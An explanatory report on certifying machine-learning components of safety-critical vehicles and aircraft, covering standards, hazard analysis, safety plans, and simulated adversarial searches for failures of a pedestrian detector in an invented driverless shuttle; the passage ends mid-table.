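# Safety certification of machine-learning software through virtual and physical adversarial testing

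## What does it mean to certify a machine-learning system, and why test it adversarially?

In safety certification, an independent party gives written assurance that a product meets specified safety requirements. Aircraft and trains, including their software, have been certified for decades, but the methods assessors use to examine ordinary software work poorly on machine-learning components. These are pieces of software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that picks out pedestrians in camera images. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and reported that no certification method for such software yet existed. Much of the evidence for certification has to come from tests, particularly adversarial tests, which search for the conditions in which a system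 fails.

This section concerns safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill or injure people or cause serious damage. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives reactor controls, anti-lock brakes and hospital ventilators as examples. A hazard is a state of such a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A car that has failed to register a pedestrian on a crossing is in a hazardous state even if the pedestrian steps back in time. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates, so a certified system can still cause harm.

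Certification also covers only the system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the designers intend it to work. One car's ODD might be motorways in daylight and good weather. The National Academies point out that keeping a system inside its ODD is itself a technical problem, because a car that uses a learned camera system to check for fog is subject to that camera system's errors.

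Approval normally applies to the whole vehicle or aircraft, so someone has to define the boundaries of the learned part. The draft aviation standard *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), as presented by a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, defines that part as one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run, and treats them as a single unit for assurance.

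### Who gives the assurance

In certification, the applicant seeks approval, the assessor independently examines the evidence, and the authority decides. How much each does depends on the industry. In aviation, an authority certifies the product. It sets high-level airworthiness objectives and recognises certain industry standards as acceptable ways of meeting them. European railways also require an independent assessment before anyone can apply for safety approval. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes both arrangements and contrasts them with the car industry, where no authority certifies individual pieces of equipment. A new vehicle model must instead conform to national and international rules when it comes to market. Under this type approval, an authority examines the design once, and its approval covers every car built to that design. Manufacturers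 voluntarily follow other standards, including ISO 26262, which deals with failures of a car's electronics and software.

In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards. The regulator does not approve a model before sale, but it can investigate and order a recall afterwards. American law also calls this certification, although it lacks the third party in the definition above. Under such a system, cars can be sold before anyone outside the company has looked at the test results.

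### Why assurance built for code does not carry over

To assure conventional software, engineers mainly trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. ISO 26262 and its aviation counterpart, DO-178C, use both checks.

This works well on code, as a made-up braking rule shows: the car must brake if an obstacle is nearer than the stopping distance and the car is moving faster than 5 km/h. A reviewer can identify the requirement behind each condition and the line that implements it. For the most critical aviation software, DO-178C requires a strict form of coverage called modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here. In the first, both conditions hold and the car brakes. In the other two, each condition fails in turn while the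 other holds, and the car does not brake. If a line never runs during testing, either a test is missing or the line has no requirement behind it.

Suppose a learned pedestrian detector now identifies the obstacle. Training has adjusted its millions of numerical parameters, called weights, until it makes few errors on a collection of labelled images. No line of code implements the requirement "detect pedestrians", and nobody can say which weights deal with a child in a dark coat. Code coverage is even less useful, because every image, even a photograph of an empty street, runs through essentially the same arithmetic. A single test case can therefore yield 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observed in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025). After a series of workshops with Swedish automotive experts, Borg, Englund and colleagues had similarly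 concluded in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) that ISO 26262's source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply to a deep neural network.

The National Academies treat the training examples as the detector's specification, in place of a written one. This specification is incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. The detector can also learn the wrong pattern from the examples. In one case the National Academies cite, a system for telling bears from dogs had come to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a program has no bug in the usual sense. It runs as built, and the danger arises because the engineers built something different from what they wanted. A newer road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, addresses this kind of hazard, in which no part has failed.

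A typical detector with frozen weights will normally return the same answer to the same image on the same hardware. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C presupposes deterministic software and that a neural network violates this presupposition. That is true of language models that choose their words partly by chance, but misleading for a typical detector. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise write that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, but that their logic comes from correlations in the data and no human wrote it down as a requirement. *Fifty Years* quotes a better description of the problem from an earlier report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

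Mathematical proof has worked for small networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recounts how Katz and colleagues proved exact safety properties of a network that implemented an aircraft collision-avoidance system. But the problem is NP-complete, so the computing time of every known method grows explosively in the worst case, and the paper puts the practical limit for exact proof at a few thousand neurons. Even with faster computers, proving that a detector finds every pedestrian would require a formal statement of what makes an image contain a pedestrian, and nobody has one. The National Academies conclude that verification has to fall back on testing. Proof and run-time monitoring are still useful alongside testing, because a literature review that *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarises found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality.

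The shortfall is hard to quantify precisely. An error rate of 5 per cent is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the National Academies compare this with failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The first is a rate of wrong labels per picture, while the second is a rate of dangerous failures, usually per hour of operation. A car also captures a pedestrian in many successive frames, often with more than one sensor, so a single wrong label may not cause a dangerous failure. Even so, the gap is so large that regulators have started with the least dangerous uses. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would at first accept no learned component at the two highest levels of criticality. Their American example is a small network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can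 ignore them.

### What ordinary driving and flying cannot show

If inspection fails, one might simply run the system for a long time and count the accidents. The arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose fatal accidents occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *r*, this chance must be no more than 0.05, which gives

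*n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*.

Human drivers in the United States have on the order of one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Just to show that it is no worse than this benchmark, a system must drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need almost fourteen years to cover that distance. A single fatal crash along the way would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles.

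Demonstrating safety through testing is even harder in aviation, because flying is already so safe. The National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. By the same formula, showing that a system matches this rate would take about 27 million flights without a fatal accident. A thousand aircraft making five flights a day would need about fifteen years to complete them.

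A large fleet in commercial service can cover such distances, but only after approval, when passengers and pedestrians are already exposed to the risk that certification is meant to control beforehand. The formula also holds only if the system stays the same. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, even changing the hardware or software platform that runs a trained model requires an analysis of which evidence engineers must renew, and earlier certification does not carry over automatically. Learned systems change often, and they should. The National Academies want developers to collect new data and retrain whenever a vehicle meets something unfamiliar. Retraining makes the system safer but weakens the statistical case for it, because the miles were driven by an earlier version.

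Distance driven is a useful measure when the event is common enough. An annex to ISO 21448, described by Delseny and colleagues, uses field data on rear-end collisions among cars without automatic emergency braking to estimate how many kilometres of driving engineers need to collect at each speed limit to test such a brake. Rear-end collisions are far more frequent than deaths, and the brake performs only one function. The method does not work for a whole driving system, whose worst failures may each require a rare combination of circumstances.

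### Searching for failure

Most test miles are much alike. The ten-thousandth hour on a dry motorway adds little to what the first thousand showed, while a low sun behind a cyclist on a wet road may not occur at all. Adversarial testing focuses on these rare, difficult conditions. The tester starts from a scenario, which describes a course of events with parameters that can vary. For example, a pedestrian crosses from behind a parked van, and the parameters are her walking speed, the light and the car's distance. Fixing every parameter gives one test case. The search then uses the results of earlier cases to choose later ones, moving towards combinations in which the car hits the pedestrian or comes closest to hitting her.

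Adversarial testing looks for two kinds of conditions. Some arise naturally, like fog, glare, worn road markings or an unusual vehicle. Others are deliberate attacks, which use inputs or objects made to cause an error. The National Academies show a picture of a school bus that a network labels an ostrich after changes to the pixels too small for the eye to notice. An attacker would need access to the image data to do this to a car, but researchers have also fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects. In machine-learning research, "adversarial" often refers only to deliberate attacks. A wider meaning that includes natural conditions is more useful for safety, because a pedestrian the car fails to detect is in the same danger whether the cause was glare or a sticker.

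EASA recognises this kind of testing. Its paper for a 2026 regional aviation meeting includes robustness testing in the evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. One confirmed failure from an adversarial search is enough to refute the claim that a system always meets a requirement. But the share of failing cases does not directly measure how often the system would fail in service, because the search targets failures. If a search finds no failures, the system may be robust or the search may have been poor.

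### Virtual and physical tests

A virtual test simulates the environment and often the vehicle. Testers can study crashes without hurting anyone, run thousands of cases in parallel, repeat a case exactly while changing a single parameter, and read the true position of every object from the simulator's memory. By 2018, Borg and colleagues were recommending simulated test cases for the whole system. However, simulators can leave out or get wrong details such as reflections on wet asphalt, the noise of a particular radar, or the grip of a worn tyre. A network can also react to image details that no human would think worth modelling, so a pass or a failure in simulation may not recur on the track. This difference between simulated and physical outcomes is called the reality gap.

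A physical test, whether in a laboratory, on a track, in the air or on the road, exposes the real system to real light and surfaces. It also reveals faults that come from the hardware on which the network runs. Engineers train a model on powerful computers and then transfer it to a small onboard processor, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the transfer can introduce subtle discrepancies. But each physical test takes time, crews and equipment. Testers cannot reproduce weather on demand, and the most informative cases are the ones most likely to injure somebody, so testers usually replace the pedestrian with a foam dummy. They can run few physical tests compared with virtual ones, so they have to choose them carefully.

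### The sequence

Put together, these considerations lead to a staged examination:

1. Safety plan: the document that lists the hazards, the requirements drawn from them and the evidence promised for each.
2. Virtual test plan: the scenarios, the simulator and the method of search.
3. Physical test plan: the cases to repeat on real hardware and the way to run them.
4. Pre-test safety assessment: the review that decides whether the physical tests can go ahead without unacceptable risk to staff and bystanders.
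5. Tests: the virtual search, then the physical runs.
6. Independent review: the assessor's examination of the evidence.
7. Decision: approval, refusal or approval with limits.

These seven steps combine parts of existing schemes, and no single law or standard prescribes them. The path from hazard analysis through requirements and testing to certification follows the general pattern of functional-safety assessment that the National Academies set out. The compulsory independent assessment comes from European railway rules. The safety plan in ISO 26262 mainly schedules a project's safety work, whereas the plan in the first step also includes the hazards, the requirements and the promised evidence. Engineers may also need to return to earlier steps. The physical test plan stays provisional until the virtual search finds cases worth repeating, and a failure that nobody foresaw means revisiting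 the list of hazards.

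## How does a hazard analysis become a safety plan?

A hazard analysis lists dangerous states. Engineers turn the list into a safety plan by deciding how serious each hazard is, what will keep it from causing harm, and what evidence would show that the protection works. Existing schemes spread this content over several documents. Under ISO 26262, engineers put the hazards and their ratings in a hazard analysis and risk assessment. The requirements and test results go into a safety case, a written argument that the product is safe enough. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, describes a 2021 French decree that requires the organiser of a driverless transport service to write a preliminary safety case, including a test programme, for its particular route.

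### Describing the system

As an invented example, a driverless shuttle runs a fixed route through a town at up to 25 km/h. Its cameras feed a learned pedestrian detector, and a conventional program brakes when the detector reports somebody in the shuttle's path. The ODD covers the mapped route in daylight, on dry or wet roads. Vans may park along the kerb, and a pedestrian may step out from behind one.

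The shuttle moves at 6.94 m/s. Half a second passes between the detector's report and the start of braking, and the brakes then slow the shuttle by 4 m/s². The stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 6.94 × 0.5 + 6.94²/(2 × 4) ≈ 3.5 + 6.0 = 9.5 m.

The company also wants 1.5 m to spare, so the detector must report the pedestrian while she is at least 11 m ahead. If worn tyres cut the braking to 3 m/s², the shuttle would hit her at about 6 km/h even if the detector reported her at exactly 11 m. If she steps out only 8 m ahead, no detector can prevent the collision at this speed.

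In practice, descriptions of the operational design domain (ODD) start broad and become narrower. Régnier and colleagues worked on PRISSMA, a French project on approving automated vehicles. Its first shuttle was in principle to handle all urban signs, all weather, and both day and night. For one trial, the project listed the manoeuvres one by one and excluded roundabouts, U-turns and merging because the test track did not include them. Limiting the ODD to what a team can test is sound practice, as long as the approval has the same limits.

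### Four ways to look for hazards

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. Analysts take each function of the shuttle, such as emergency braking, and ask what would happen in each driving situation if it failed to act, acted without cause or acted wrongly. They would find faults such as a broken camera cable or a crashed brake controller. For each hazard, they write a safety goal, such as "the shuttle must brake for a pedestrian in its path". They then refine the goal into functional requirements, technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements.

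A detector that overlooks a woman standing against a low sun has not malfunctioned in this sense, so the analysis can miss this hazard. The later steps are affected too. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed the software methods in the edition then in force, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the program, about three quarters of the verification methods become unusable, but 97 per cent of the testing methods remain usable. Engineers who may never be able to interpret the network can therefore still gain a great deal by specifying something testable about it, even something as partial as "reports a pedestrian by 11 m".

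ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. Analysts applying it pair each functional insufficiency, which is a limit of the system's performance or a gap in its specification, with a triggering condition, the circumstance that turns it into dangerous behaviour. For the shuttle, the insufficiency is the detector's poor performance on backlit figures, and the low sun is a triggering condition. Régnier and colleagues, who worked from a draft of the standard, describe searching both from known weaknesses to the conditions that would expose them and from known conditions to new weaknesses.

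An engineer can learn much about a radar's weaknesses from physics, but a learned detector's weaknesses depend on its training images and are harder to predict. Checklists help, and Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, cite a catalogue of 1,470 hazards that could affect computer vision. But people compile such catalogues from what they already know confuses cameras, so even a list this long can omit things that confuse a network.

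ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, links the pairs into a longer chain. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) explains that analysts must trace how a triggering condition activates a fault or insufficiency, how this causes an error in the AI component, and how the error spreads through the system. On the shuttle, low sun exposes a weakness in the detector, which was trained on few images of backlit pedestrians. The detector misses a pedestrian, and the shuttle drives on. Each link suggests a different remedy, such as a sun visor, more training images or a second sensor.

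Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it at all, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. For the shuttle's brake command, they would find several dangerous cases, including failing to brake for a pedestrian the detector misses, making needless emergency stops that throw standing passengers to the floor, and releasing the brake too soon. In the last case, the shuttle stops correctly for a pedestrian, but the detector loses her when she bends down to pick up her keys, and the shuttle moves off.

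STPA is particularly useful when every part works but the combination is dangerous. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) gives a hypothetical example for the US Navy, although it uses a different method to analyse it. Two robots each carry a hazardous package to the same person, who leaves after the first delivery. If the second robot arrives late, it may hand its package to a stranger, even though it has walked and navigated well. Learned components complicate the last step of STPA, in which analysts explain why a controller would give the wrong command. They can establish that the shuttle treated the road as clear, but they cannot read the reason from the network. STPA also does not produce probabilities, so a team that needs a failure rate has to get it elsewhere.

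The American military standard MIL-STD-882E, published as the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), is a general method for identifying, classifying and mitigating hazards. Analysts give each hazard a severity category and a probability level, which together determine its place in a risk matrix. For software, analysts must instead consider potential severity together with "the degree of control that software exercises over the hardware", according to the rule quoted in slides from NDIA, an American defence-industry association. A program that fires a weapon by itself therefore needs more scrutiny than one that advises an operator, even if the worst outcome is the same.

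Nagy and Sivapragasam found that this ranking works as well for learned functions as for ordinary code. However, the standard puts software in the most demanding class if it acts autonomously or semi-autonomously and its failure could be catastrophic. The tasks for this class include code-level analysis, such as the strict coverage measure used for aircraft software, and developers cannot meaningfully perform them on a neural network.

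A carmaker would normally apply ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 together. STPA is a technique rather than a certification scheme, so the carmaker can use it within either standard. A further standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks.

### Rating the hazard and choosing the protection

ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to the situation, and how well the driver or others can still avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D (the strictest), or no special level. A shuttle can kill a pedestrian even at 25 km/h. It passes parked vehicles on every trip, it has no driver, and the pedestrian has about a second to get out of the way. Any malfunction that could cause this hazard is therefore rated ASIL D, and every requirement derived from the safety goal inherits that level.

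Analysts can lower such a rating without making anything safer if they define situations narrowly. If they describe the situation as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in heavy rain", exposure looks rare and the level drops, but several such situations may together be common. An assessor should check how finely the applicant has divided the situations, as well as the rating of each.

Régnier and colleagues describe a similar evaluation for harm that occurs without a malfunction, but it does not end in an ASIL. The risk counts as mitigated if the scenario cannot lead to harm or if every driver can control it. A driverless shuttle has no driver, so only the first condition can be met.

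Likelihood is hard to estimate for a learned component because it depends on both how often the condition occurs and how often the detector then fails. Traffic counts can supply the first figure, but the second requires testing. Under MIL-STD-882E, analysts without frequency data are to use verbal descriptions of probability instead, according to NDIA's slides. These descriptions are reasonable for setting initial priorities, but it would be a mistake to treat them as measurements in the final argument.

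The best protection is to remove the hazard. The town could ban parking along the narrowest stretch, so that no van hides a pedestrian there. Elsewhere the shuttle could slow to 20 km/h, which reduces the required detection distance from 11 m to about 8.1 m. A warning chime is much weaker because it depends on the pedestrian hearing it and reacting.

Another option is to give the learned component less control. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend this for the military standard. They want developers to justify using machine learning at all and to document whether a human or conventional technology could check its decisions. If the learned function has redundant protection, a catastrophic hazard falls into the second most demanding class, which does not require the code-level analysis. The shuttle could carry a laser scanner with a conventional program that brakes for any solid object in the shuttle's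 path, regardless of the detector's output. A remote human supervisor would help much less, because the shuttle would travel 7 of the 11 metres during one second of reaction time. The scanner would protect pedestrians in view whom the detector misses, but not those hidden behind a van, because neither the scanner nor the camera can see through it.

### How reliable does the model have to be?

The 11 m requirement does not specify how often the detector may fail to meet it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a limit of this kind for an aircraft system. The system uses a neural network to detect No Entry signs during taxiing so that it can alert a distracted crew.

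The pilots are still watching for signs, so a faulty or missing alert is a minor failure, which the guidance allows once per thousand flight hours. A fault tree, a diagram of the events that could lead to a failure, is then used to divide this allowance among the parts of the system. The learned component may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

It does not decide on a single picture. It examines 12 successive images and confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least 6, so it fails only when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, the chance of failure is

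P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(12−*i*), summed over *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches the limit at *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires *p* to be no more than 0.1, at which the formula gives about 5 failures in 100,000. A network that is wrong about one image in ten can thus, on paper, belong to a component that fails less than once in 5,000 operations.

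The calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors in successive images are independent, which is false. If glare hides a sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network either finds a given sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. With the same error rate of 0.1 per image, the component would then fail at one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the assumption is false, but argues that it serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them with realistic, correlated images. This answer is adequate only if they also test the whole component against the original limit of 2 in 10,000, because a good score per image does not show that the component meets that limit. By the earlier formula for accident-free driving, the direct test would take about 15,000 independent encounters without a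 miss, which is a strong reason to run many of them in simulation. Pai also leaves false detections out of the model and says that the requirements are too optimistic as a result.

Voting over several images also takes time. If the shuttle's camera took 20 images a second, a vote over 12 of them could last 0.6 seconds, and the shuttle would travel 4.2 m in the meantime. To confirm the pedestrian by 11 m, the camera would need to have her in view from about 15 m.

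### One row of the plan

The applicant can now put each requirement into the plan, along with the evidence it promises to provide. Here is the invented shuttle's row for the parked van. The test criterion is the rule for passing a single run, and the campaign criterion is the rule for the whole set of runs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The shuttle does not stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. |
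| Conditions | Mapped route, daylight, dry or wet road, speed up to 25 km/h |
| Harm and rating | Death or severe injury; ASIL D for malfunctions |
| Known causes | Detector misses a backlit or darkly dressed person; camera or brake fault; van hides the pedestrian too long; brakes release too soon |
| Protection | Lower speed where the view is short; independent laser scanner; parking ban on the narrowest stretch |
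| R1 | The detector confirms the pedestrian while she is at least 11 m ahead. |
| R2 | Braking begins within 0.5 s of confirmation. |
| R3 | The brakes slow the shuttle by at least 4 m/s² on every permitted surface. |
| R4 | The shuttle slows wherever a parked vehicle could hide a pedestrian too long for R1. |
| R5 | The shuttle stays still until the pedestrian has left its path. |
| Analysis | R4: sight lines along the whole route. R2 and R3: effects of single faults |
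| Virtual tests | R1, R4, R5: search over light, clothing, walking speed and the van's position |
| Physical tests | R2, R3: measurements on the finished shuttle. R1, R4, R5: selected cases on a track with a moving dummy |
| Test criterion | The shuttle stops at least 1.5 m short of the pedestrian. |
| Campaign criterion | A maximum failure rate and a level of confidence, both agreed with the assessor before testing |
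| Reasons to reopen | A new cause, a missed requirement, a changed component or a changed route |

The choice of evidence for each requirement depends on what each method can test well. Simulation suits R1 because there are too many combinations of light, clothing and position to test on a track. R3 depends on real tyres and asphalt, which a simulator may represent badly, so one afternoon of braking tests gives better evidence. R2 has to be tested on the shuttle's own processor. Analysis works for R4 because the route is fixed and surveyors can check the sight lines at every parking bay.

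European rules limit this freedom. According to Régnier and colleagues, the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems allows simulation as evidence for type approval but forbids approval based on simulation alone. The authority must carry out or witness certain physical tests. Régnier and colleagues list track tests for collision avoidance and public-road tests for the response to road layouts and national traffic rules.

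### How hazards go missing

Experienced engineers can overlook a hazard even in a small system. In the aircraft example, the original safety assessment distinguished between an alert system that had stopped working and one that gave an unnecessary alert. It treated a missing alert as a case of the first, and the plan had no separate entry for it. Pai points out that an alert can be missing while every part of the system is running, because the network has not recognised the sign. This may be the most important failure for a learned component.

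The National Academies suggest that several teams write the requirements independently and treat good agreement between them as evidence that the requirements are valid. This should catch the kind of slips Pai found. It works less well when the teams share the same gaps in knowledge, since teams with the same training and checklists may well agree on an incomplete list. Disagreement is probably more useful than agreement, because it identifies a specific entry to examine.

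Software tools for explaining a model's behaviour can also mislead. Priyadershi and colleagues, all at the chipmaker NVIDIA, object to SHAP, a popular method that ranks input features by their influence on a prediction, because a ranking does not show how a condition leads to dangerous behaviour. In one of their driving examples, the actual cause, a change in brightness, ranked only eighth. They prefer causal models, which represent causes and effects as arrows. However, when they fitted one to 1,996 driving clips with seven kinds of image disturbance, the model contained a path to the vehicle's behaviour from only three. The other four, fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors, never appeared in the graph, although comparing clean and disturbed clips showed that all seven had an effect. An analyst who relied on the graph would have left rain out of the plan. Priyadershi and colleagues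 acknowledge that their preference also rests on a strict reading of what the standards mean by a cause.

Some hazards arise only after the analysts write their list, as new kinds of vehicles appear on the streets and people find new uses for old ones. The National Academies recommend retraining the system to handle such changes. When developers do this, they should also add each change to the safety plan, either as a new cause of a listed hazard or as a new hazard, with its own requirements and tests.

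### When a result reopens the plan

A test can fail for several reasons, and engineers should identify the right one before they repair anything. The detector may have failed to meet a correct requirement, the requirement may have been too weak, or the hazard analysis may have omitted a cause. If the team only retrains the detector on the failed case, the next run will probably pass, but the safety plan may still contain a wrong number.

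Results for one component can also change the requirements for another. If the track tests show that the shuttle brakes at only 3.5 m/s² on wet leaves, the stopping distance grows to 10.4 m, and the detector must report the pedestrian at 11.9 m instead of 11 m. Every earlier run in which it reported her between 11 and 11.9 m now fails, even though the detector has not changed. Engineers can find these runs quickly if the plan records the assumptions behind each number and the tests that depend on it. The company could also fit better tyres, lower the speed or remove leaf-covered roads from the ODD, and each choice would change different entries in the plan.

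Under ISO 21448, as Régnier and colleagues describe it, a system goes through the whole process again after a design change. This is expensive for a system that is retrained often, and its developers will be tempted to repeat only the tests that seem relevant. That may be defensible for a new brake pad, but retraining can alter the detector's response to any image, including those it used to get right. After retraining, the brake measurements are still valid, but the old results for R1 and R5 are not.

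The plan also covers the period after approval. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must notify the authorities immediately of safety-critical occurrences and report within one month any others that they need to remedy. They must also show every year that performance in service is consistent with the assessment made before the vehicle went on sale, and explain how they have dealt with any significant new safety problem.

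## How does a virtual test plan find failures?

The shuttle's safety plan promises a search over light, clothing, walking speed and the van's position. The virtual test plan sets out how the applicant will carry out that search. The applicant should write it before the first run, because a team that can change the ranges or the pass rule after seeing the results can make almost any system pass. For the parked van, the entries might be:

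| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software version | Detector weights, braking program and settings, each with a version number |
| Simulator version | Simulator, town map, camera and brake models, random seeds |
| Scenario | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and crosses the shuttle's path |
| Parameter ranges | Walking speed 0.5 to 3 m/s; point of emergence 5 to 30 m ahead; sun 0 to 60° above the horizon; five clothing colours; dry or wet road |
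| Safety score | Smallest gap to the pedestrian while the shuttle is moving and she is in its path, minus 1.5 m |
| Search method | Covering array, then simulated annealing from the lowest-scoring cases |
| Computing budget | 10,000 runs |
| Stopping rule | Use the whole budget, even after the first failure |
| Test criterion | A score of zero or more |

This list is one reasonable arrangement, and no standard prescribes it. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), ISO 21448 requires a verification strategy and tests of both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, while ISO/PAS 8800 sets objectives for AI components without specifying the methods.

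The parameter ranges come from the operational design domain (ODD). Esen and Liao (2023), in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, describe a self-parking car whose ODD limits it to 2.8 m/s and to driving lanes that are at least 3 m wide and free of snow and ice. In their main scenario, which resembles the shuttle's, two pedestrians walk out from between parked cars, and the nearer one may hide the other. Esen and Liao drew their test cases from within the ODD's limits.

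Random seeds belong in the plan because some driving software responds differently to the same situation from one run to the next. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found this problem in all four open-source autopilots they tested. Two could give different results depending on the order in which their software modules ran, and the other two chose some settings at random. The team fixed the order and the settings, which made the results repeatable but tested only one of the ways each autopilot can behave. The alternative is to run every case many times and keep the worst score.

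### Turning a requirement into a score

A verdict of pass or fail is enough to judge a run, but a search also needs to know how close a passing run came to failing. Engineers can get such a number by writing the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, used it to test a simulated self-driving car. In simplified form, the rules are:

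- "The gap is at least 1.5 m" becomes the gap minus 1.5 m.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the run, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" takes the larger.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.

A positive result means that the run met the requirement, a negative one means that it did not, and the size is the margin. "The gap to the pedestrian is always at least 1.5 m" therefore becomes

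score = min over *t* of (gap(*t*) − 1.5 m) = smallest gap − 1.5 m.

The shuttle needs 9.5 m to stop from 25 km/h. If the detector reports the pedestrian at 12 m, the shuttle stops 2.5 m short of her and scores +1.0 m. If the detector reports her at 10 m, the shuttle stops 0.5 m short and scores −1.0 m, which violates the requirement even though the shuttle did not touch her.

The formula needs an exception because a pedestrian may walk up to a shuttle that has already stopped. Esen and Liao's safety goal makes the same exception, ruling out collisions with pedestrians only while the car is moving. In temporal logic, the requirement becomes "the shuttle is not moving, or the gap is at least 1.5 m". If "moving" means faster than 0.1 m/s, the score at each instant is the larger of 0.1 − *v* and gap − 1.5. The run with the report at 10 m now scores −0.88 instead of −1.0. The run still fails,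 but the score now mixes metres per second with metres, which can change which of two failures a search ranks as worse. The shuttle's plan avoids this problem by measuring the gap only while the shuttle moves.

The gap cannot fall below zero, so every collision scores −1.5 m, regardless of impact speed. The shuttle would hit the pedestrian at about 12 km/h with a report at 8 m and at about 19 km/h with a report at 6 m, but a search would give both collisions the same score. Engineers can distinguish them by also subtracting an amount that grows with the impact speed.

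Scoring only safety also rewards a vehicle for doing nothing. In the 2024 tests, Li and colleagues recorded no lane-change defects for the autopilot Autoware because it stayed in its lane in all 381 cases. The shuttle would need a second requirement, such as reaching the next stop within a time limit.

### Running the search

The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a value for every parameter.
2. Simulate the run and record all positions and speeds.
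3. Compute the safety score from the record.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next values, and return to step 2.

Suppose the first run has the sun 45° above the horizon. The detector reports the pedestrian at 14 m, and the score is +3.0 m. With the sun at 25°, the detector reports the pedestrian at 12.6 m and the score falls to +1.6 m, so the search continues to lower the sun. At 10°, the detector reports the pedestrian at 10 m and the score is −1.0 m, so the search has found a failure.

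If a search only moves towards lower scores, it can get stuck at a case that scores lower than its neighbours but still passes. Simulated annealing reduces this risk by accepting some steps to higher scores, often at first and more rarely later. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of cases. It selects those with the lowest scores, combines the parameters of two "parents" and makes small random changes to the result. For example, a parent with a low sun and pale clothing and another with a high sun and dark clothing could produce a case with a low sun and dark clothing.

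*Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, 2022) applied methods of this kind to a neural network that keeps a car in its lane. Each test case was a road, and the search looked for roads on which the car strayed furthest from the centre of its lane. The study judged each method by how many roads were valid, how many of those caused failures, and how varied the failures were. Variety matters because a search can waste effort finding the same failure again. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 330 scenarios from a tool called DoppelTest. The scenarios included 52 accidents, but only 4 were distinct, and the rest differed from those 4 only in objects that did not affect how the car drove.

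### Separating system failures from unavoidable collisions

The engineers cannot tell from a low score alone what caused it. To find out, they can repeat each run with a perfect detector, which takes the pedestrian's true position from the simulator and reports her as soon as she comes into view. In the invented cases below, she walks 1 m from the edge of the van to the shuttle's path and is clear of the path after 3.5 m.

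| Walking speed | Comes into view at | Sun | Detector reports her at | Score | Score with perfect detector | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 16 m | 45° | 14 m | +3.0 m | +5.0 m | Pass |
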